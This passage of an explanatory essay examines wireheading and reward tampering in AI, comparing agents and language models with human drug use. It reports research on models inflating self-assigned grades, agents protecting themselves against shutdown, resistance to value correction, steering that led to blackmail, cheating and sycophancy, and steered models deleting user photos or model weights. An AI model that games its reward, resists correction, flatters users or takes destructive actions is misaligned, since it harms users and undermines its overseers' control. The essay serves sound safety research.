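Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined this possibility in 2011 by imagining a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent choose its own sensor readings. They showed that a reinforcement-learning agent would use the box to give itself the maximum reward. Hibbard considers this a precise analogue of Olds and Milner's experiment on rats. An agent that sought only knowledge would have no use for the box, because it would learn nothing about the world from it.

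Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple version of the result. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, and that one action, always available, sets the reward to 1. Honest work earns at most w on each step, where w is less than 1. With a discount factor γ, an agent that tampers on every step collects:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

An agent that works honestly for one step, and then does whatever pays best, collects at most:

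w + γ / (1 − γ)

Tampering at every step is worth at least 1 − w more than starting with a step of honest work, and 1 − w is always positive. If γ is 0.9 and w is 0.8, tampering at every step is worth 10, while starting with one step of honest work is worth at most 9.8.

The agent's patience doesn't affect this result, because the gap is the same for every value of γ. But people often refuse drugs because they foresee later harm, as in the example based on Heyman's theory. The proof rules out such harm by assuming that tampering gives the full reward every time and never stops working.

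Ring and Orseau also concluded that, under reasonable conditions, their reinforcement-learning agent would behave as if its only task were to survive. Unlike Niven's wirehead, an ideal reward-maximiser would protect itself, because it would receive no more reward once switched off. A wireheaded machine could therefore endanger people as well as fail to do useful work.

The result depends on how developers design the agent. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the function that calculates the reward from tampering with the information that goes into it. They ask when either becomes an instrumental goal, meaning a means to some other goal, and describe design principles that prevent both. For example, if an agent is rewarded for cleaning a room and judges every plan by its current reward function,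 it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards, because the room would still be dirty and the current function gives no credit for that.

### Turner's reply

All of these arguments concern an agent that already aims at reward. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that training does not generally produce such an agent. In his view, reward shapes an agent by strengthening whatever led to it, but it need not become the agent's goal.

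Suppose developers press a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens what the robot was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it. The robot has never received a reward for thinking about the button. If it later learns what the button does, it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and ignores rubbish. It cares about rubbish, so it leaves the button alone, for much the same reason that Hibbard refuses methamphetamine.

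Turner also responds to theorems that guarantee a reinforcement learner will end up with the most rewarding behaviour available. These theorems assume that the learner explores thoroughly enough to find that behaviour, but real learners do not explore that thoroughly. Most people who know that heroin is rewarding still avoid it, and their brains do not force them to try it to learn its value. Selecting for an outcome also does not guarantee an agent that wants it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people make that their main aim in life.

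Turner allows that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expects intelligent agents to care about it to a lesser degree. He recommends keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can predict what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby. His argument therefore applies only to an agent that understands the button before trying it. Many nicotine users do not meet that condition, and neither did the patients who took dopamine agonists without a warning.

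### Agents that plan, and people who take the drug

Turner wrote mainly about training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning. Critics replied that these methods can still produce an agent that pursues reward.

In a hypothetical task, only one of two levers gives a reward, and an experimenter sometimes swaps them. A simple network with no memory learns to press the left lever and keeps pressing it after a swap, until further training slowly changes its behavior. This network fits Turner's description. A second network has a record of its recent rewards and is trained through many swaps. After a few unrewarded presses, it changes levers, even if its developers have frozen its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It has learned to track which lever gives the reward, although the training method did no planning.

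The example shows that one cannot infer what an agent pursues from the training method alone. The second network can only press levers, so the example does not show that it would tamper with its reward. But a more capable agent that had learned to follow reward across many tasks might treat tampering as another way to get reward.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pose another problem for Turner's argument. They learn from human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already represent the idea of reward when they first receive one. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood this when he wrote his argument, and that training might strengthen thoughts about reward after all.

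The comparison with heroin also helps his argument less than it seems to. Some people do take heroin, and most American adults use some other drug that acts on the reward system. Refusing heroin is also poor evidence that a person aims at something other than reward, because the risks of addiction, arrest and overdose make it a bad choice even for someone who cares only about lifetime pleasure. Nozick's experience machine has none of those risks, so it is a fairer test, and people disagree about whether to use it.

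### Seeking manipulation and resisting it

Whether an agent will try to manipulate its own reward is a separate question from whether it will resist when others do so. Drug users are better evidence on the first question because they take the drug themselves. Patients on dopamine agonists or with brain stimulators are more relevant to the second, since their doctors changed their desires, usually without meaning to.

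The question of resistance matters to developers who hope to shape a model by editing it directly. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers find a pattern in these numbers that goes with, say, cheerful text, and add more of that pattern while the model runs. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, suggests that if models have states that work like pleasure, developers might be able to align those states with human wellbeing.

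Steering can change a model's behaviour, but it has side effects. Williams describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the model's developer. The model blackmailed and cheated on its tasks more often when they strengthened a pattern associated with desperation, and it flattered users more when they strengthened one associated with love. A developer trying to make a model kinder could therefore make it sycophantic, much as neurologists treating stiffness with dopamine drugs led some patients to gamble.

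An altered agent might defend its new values, and Turner's argument strengthens this worry. If a robot refuses to press the reward button because doing so would change what it cares about, it has the same reason to resist developers who want to change its values. Even without wanting any reward, it might seize the button to stop anyone else from using it. If developers did change its values, it would then have reason to protect the new ones, including any they had introduced by mistake.

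The human cases support this worry only in part. The Australian factory supervisor resisted adjustments to the current that had lifted his mood, and some patients on agonists did not see that anything was wrong. But Hannah and Stephanie decided to give up an agonist while it was still affecting them, and Stephanie still judged the new urges by her old values. Dopamine drugs seem to add strong desires but leave the rest of the person much the same. An edit that changed a model's values throughout would leave it no old values by which to judge the change, so correcting such a model may be harder than these cases suggest.

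### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting tested whether language models would inflate their own reward if training allowed it. They used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions:

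- In the control condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

The effect was clearest when Llama wrote summaries. In the selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Accuracy here measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference version, so even a decent summary can score low. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition. More than half of the inflation occurred without any incentive, and control of the reward added roughly 0.37.

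Grade inflation was smaller where the right answer was clear, at about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but got about 75 per cent of the answers right, so a model can exploit its reward and still do the task.

These results match the proof's prediction, but they fit Turner's account equally well. Each high grade brought a high reward, and the training method strengthened whatever preceded the reward. A model could therefore learn to write high grades without having any concept of reward or desire for it. Olds's rats learned to press a pedal by a similar process. The models also had no chance to decline the arrangement, so the experiment cannot show what a model that understood it beforehand would choose. It does show that developers should not let a model set its own reward during training, whichever theory is right.

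### Images that models choose again and again

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* describes something more like a drug. Richard Ren and colleagues adjusted the pixels of an image step by step so that a particular model would prefer it to other things. The resulting "euphoric" images look like static to a person, but models described them as showing kittens, smiling faces and a Buddha in a garden. The team also made euphoric texts, one of which lists warm sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived choices, models preferred such a text to saving a human life.

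Ren and colleagues then let models choose repeatedly among four indistinguishable options, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to their paper. The options led to euphoric images, attractive ordinary images, unattractive ordinary images, and "dysphoric" images that the team had designed to be as unwelcome as possible. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely.

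| Model | Choices of the euphoric option over 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |
| Random choice | 25% |

The models learned from experience which option led to the images and kept choosing it. The images also raised models' ratings of their own happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, although the team had not optimised them to affect those ratings. The images therefore did more than exploit a quirk in one type of question. But unlike heroin, which works on almost anyone, an image made for one model had little or no effect on another.

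The Center for AI Safety goes too far in calling the models' behaviour "addiction-like", because people with addictions keep taking a drug despite serious harm, whereas choosing the images had no drawback for the models. A model that repeatedly chooses the nicest of four pictures may just have a stable preference. The closest the team came to adding a drawback was to offer the images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests. Compliance rose by less than 5 percentage points in most cases and usually by no more than 10.

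It is also unclear whether the models liked the images. Williams points out that a preference need not involve pleasure, just as wanting need not involve liking. The models' reports of happiness do not settle the question, because a model may be describing what a helpful assistant would feel, as an actor can describe a character's pain. Gioino (2026) reports in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that Ren and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught models to sound pleased or distressed.

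### A model that can steer itself

Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested both seeking and resisting in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They collected short passages about positive states, such as contentment and relief, and negative ones, such as dread and frustration. To make a steering pattern, they subtracted a model's average activations on the negative passages from its average activations on the positive ones. Adding this pattern pushed the model in a positive direction, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

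The researchers first checked whether steering affected later choices. A model wrote about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", and then chose which to continue in. In one version, the researchers kept the text identical and steered the model only while it reread the passages about one place. They switched the steering off before the choice, so its only trace was in the model's stored calculations. Five of the seven models still favoured a place more after positive steering and less after negative steering. In versions of one model saved at different stages of training, the effect was small at first and grew mainly when developers trained the model on which of two answers people preferred.

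The self-steering test used a single model, OLMo-2-32B, in 200 conversations per condition. The researchers told the model that they were applying an "adjustment", without saying what it did, and let it write two replies under steering. They then removed the steering and gave the model two tools for the next eight turns. One applied the adjustment to its next reply, and the other cleared it. The first of these turns had no steering, but after that the researchers applied it by default.

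| Steering imposed | Share of turns on which the model removed it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | about 35% |
| Negative, half strength | about 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random pattern | about 7% |

The model rarely gave itself positive steering, and experiencing it once did not reliably make the model choose it. After the full positive dose, the model used the steering tool on the first turn in 13.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 10 per cent for models that had experienced no steering. This difference could easily be due to chance.

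At face value, this model did not seek wireheading, and it resisted only unpleasant manipulation. Although developers might welcome both findings, the model left positive steering in place more often than it left random changes. Like the Amsterdam patients who enjoyed their hypomania, it would therefore give little warning if a pleasant edit had a harmful effect.

But the findings are hard to interpret. Negative steering makes a model write gloomy text, and a model that has just written that things are going badly may call a tool named "reset" because that is a likely next step in such a text. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that this test, unlike the zone test, could not separate the effect of the words from that of the hidden state. In one conversation, the model removed the steering and denied having any personal experiences in the same reply. Patients with poor insight can also act on a state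 they do not report, but developers often train models to issue such denials, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) gives another reason for caution about treating a button press under negative steering as proof that a model is seeking relief. The researchers steered models with a pattern derived from sentences about pain and offered them buttons. Steered and retrained models in the Qwen 2.5 family pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without steering. They did so even when the button promised no relief. Given a choice between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, one model chose the harmful one 94 per cent of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues concluded that steering had disrupted the models' avoidance of harm more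 than it had made them try to escape. Relief is a better explanation for the use of Berg and Kaiser's reset tool, which did remove the steering.

The model also may not have treated the state as its own. In a variant of the zone experiment, the text described visits by a person called Maya. Steering the passages about her visits affected the model's own choice about as much as steering the passages about its own visits had. The model seems to have attached the positive or negative quality mainly to the place. Animals also come to prefer places where they have received a drug, but they learn this from what happened to them, whereas the model learned about as readily from someone else's visits.

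### Differences between people and models

People evolved hunger, pain and attachment to others before they encountered drugs. These drives compete with the drug and sometimes outweigh it, as when rats chose contact with another rat over heroin. A language model gets its goals from human writing and from training. It may learn from the writing that friendship matters more than a chemical high, but nobody knows how firmly that value would hold against a direct source of reward. But a model also has no dopamine system that repeated doses could sensitize. These differences make both human restraint and human addiction poor guides to what a model would do.

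Withdrawal can make people look more attached to their changed desires than they are. Switching off a steering pattern is not known to cause anything equivalent in a model, and Berg and Kaiser's model seldom produced requests for positive steering after they had removed it. If an altered model did resist correction, bodily distress would not explain it, so its resistance would be better evidence than a person's that it was acting to preserve its values.

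People also keep learning throughout life, so a drug's learned value can grow with every dose, as in Redish's model. Most language models stop learning once developers release them, because their weights no longer change. Williams notes that the states researchers have identified are temporary activations. A euphoric image can therefore influence the rest of a conversation, but it leaves no craving afterward unless the model has some lasting memory or developers use the conversation for further training. The danger of a self-reinforcing attachment to reward is greatest during training, when Africa and Ting's models learned to inflate their grades.

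Fixed weights also allow an experiment that is impossible with people. A patient with a stimulator can judge the current with it on or off, but never in both states at once. Developers can keep a copy of a model from before an edit, ask both the original and the edited model whether the edit was good, and show each the other's reasons. This would not show which was right, but neither would have to rely on memory of the other state, and developers could restore the original if the edited model turned out badly.

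The last difference is that two of these experiments did not manipulate a reward signal, which in reinforcement learning is the number that drives training. Berg and Kaiser derived their pattern from passages about feelings, and strengthening it does not train the model. This is more like the continuous stimulation that lifts a patient's mood than the pulses that taught Olds's rats to press a lever. Ren's images are inputs that a model prefers, and they do not change its weights either. Africa and Ting's models did control a true reward signal, but there is no evidence that they wanted it.

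Researchers could combine these elements by building on another experiment that Williams describes. Andy Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to navigate a maze in which some squares earned reward and others lost it. They then identified a pattern in the model's activations that distinguished good outcomes from bad ones. The same pattern tracked whether the model was succeeding at unrelated problems, such as mathematics. Shifting the activations in the bad direction made the model backtrack more and express less confidence in its answers. If a model were given a control for shifting its own activations along this pattern, it could raise its own signal of success while failing at its task. Researchers could tell one copy in advance what the control did, let another discover this by using it, and compare how often each chose to raise the signal instead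 of doing the task.
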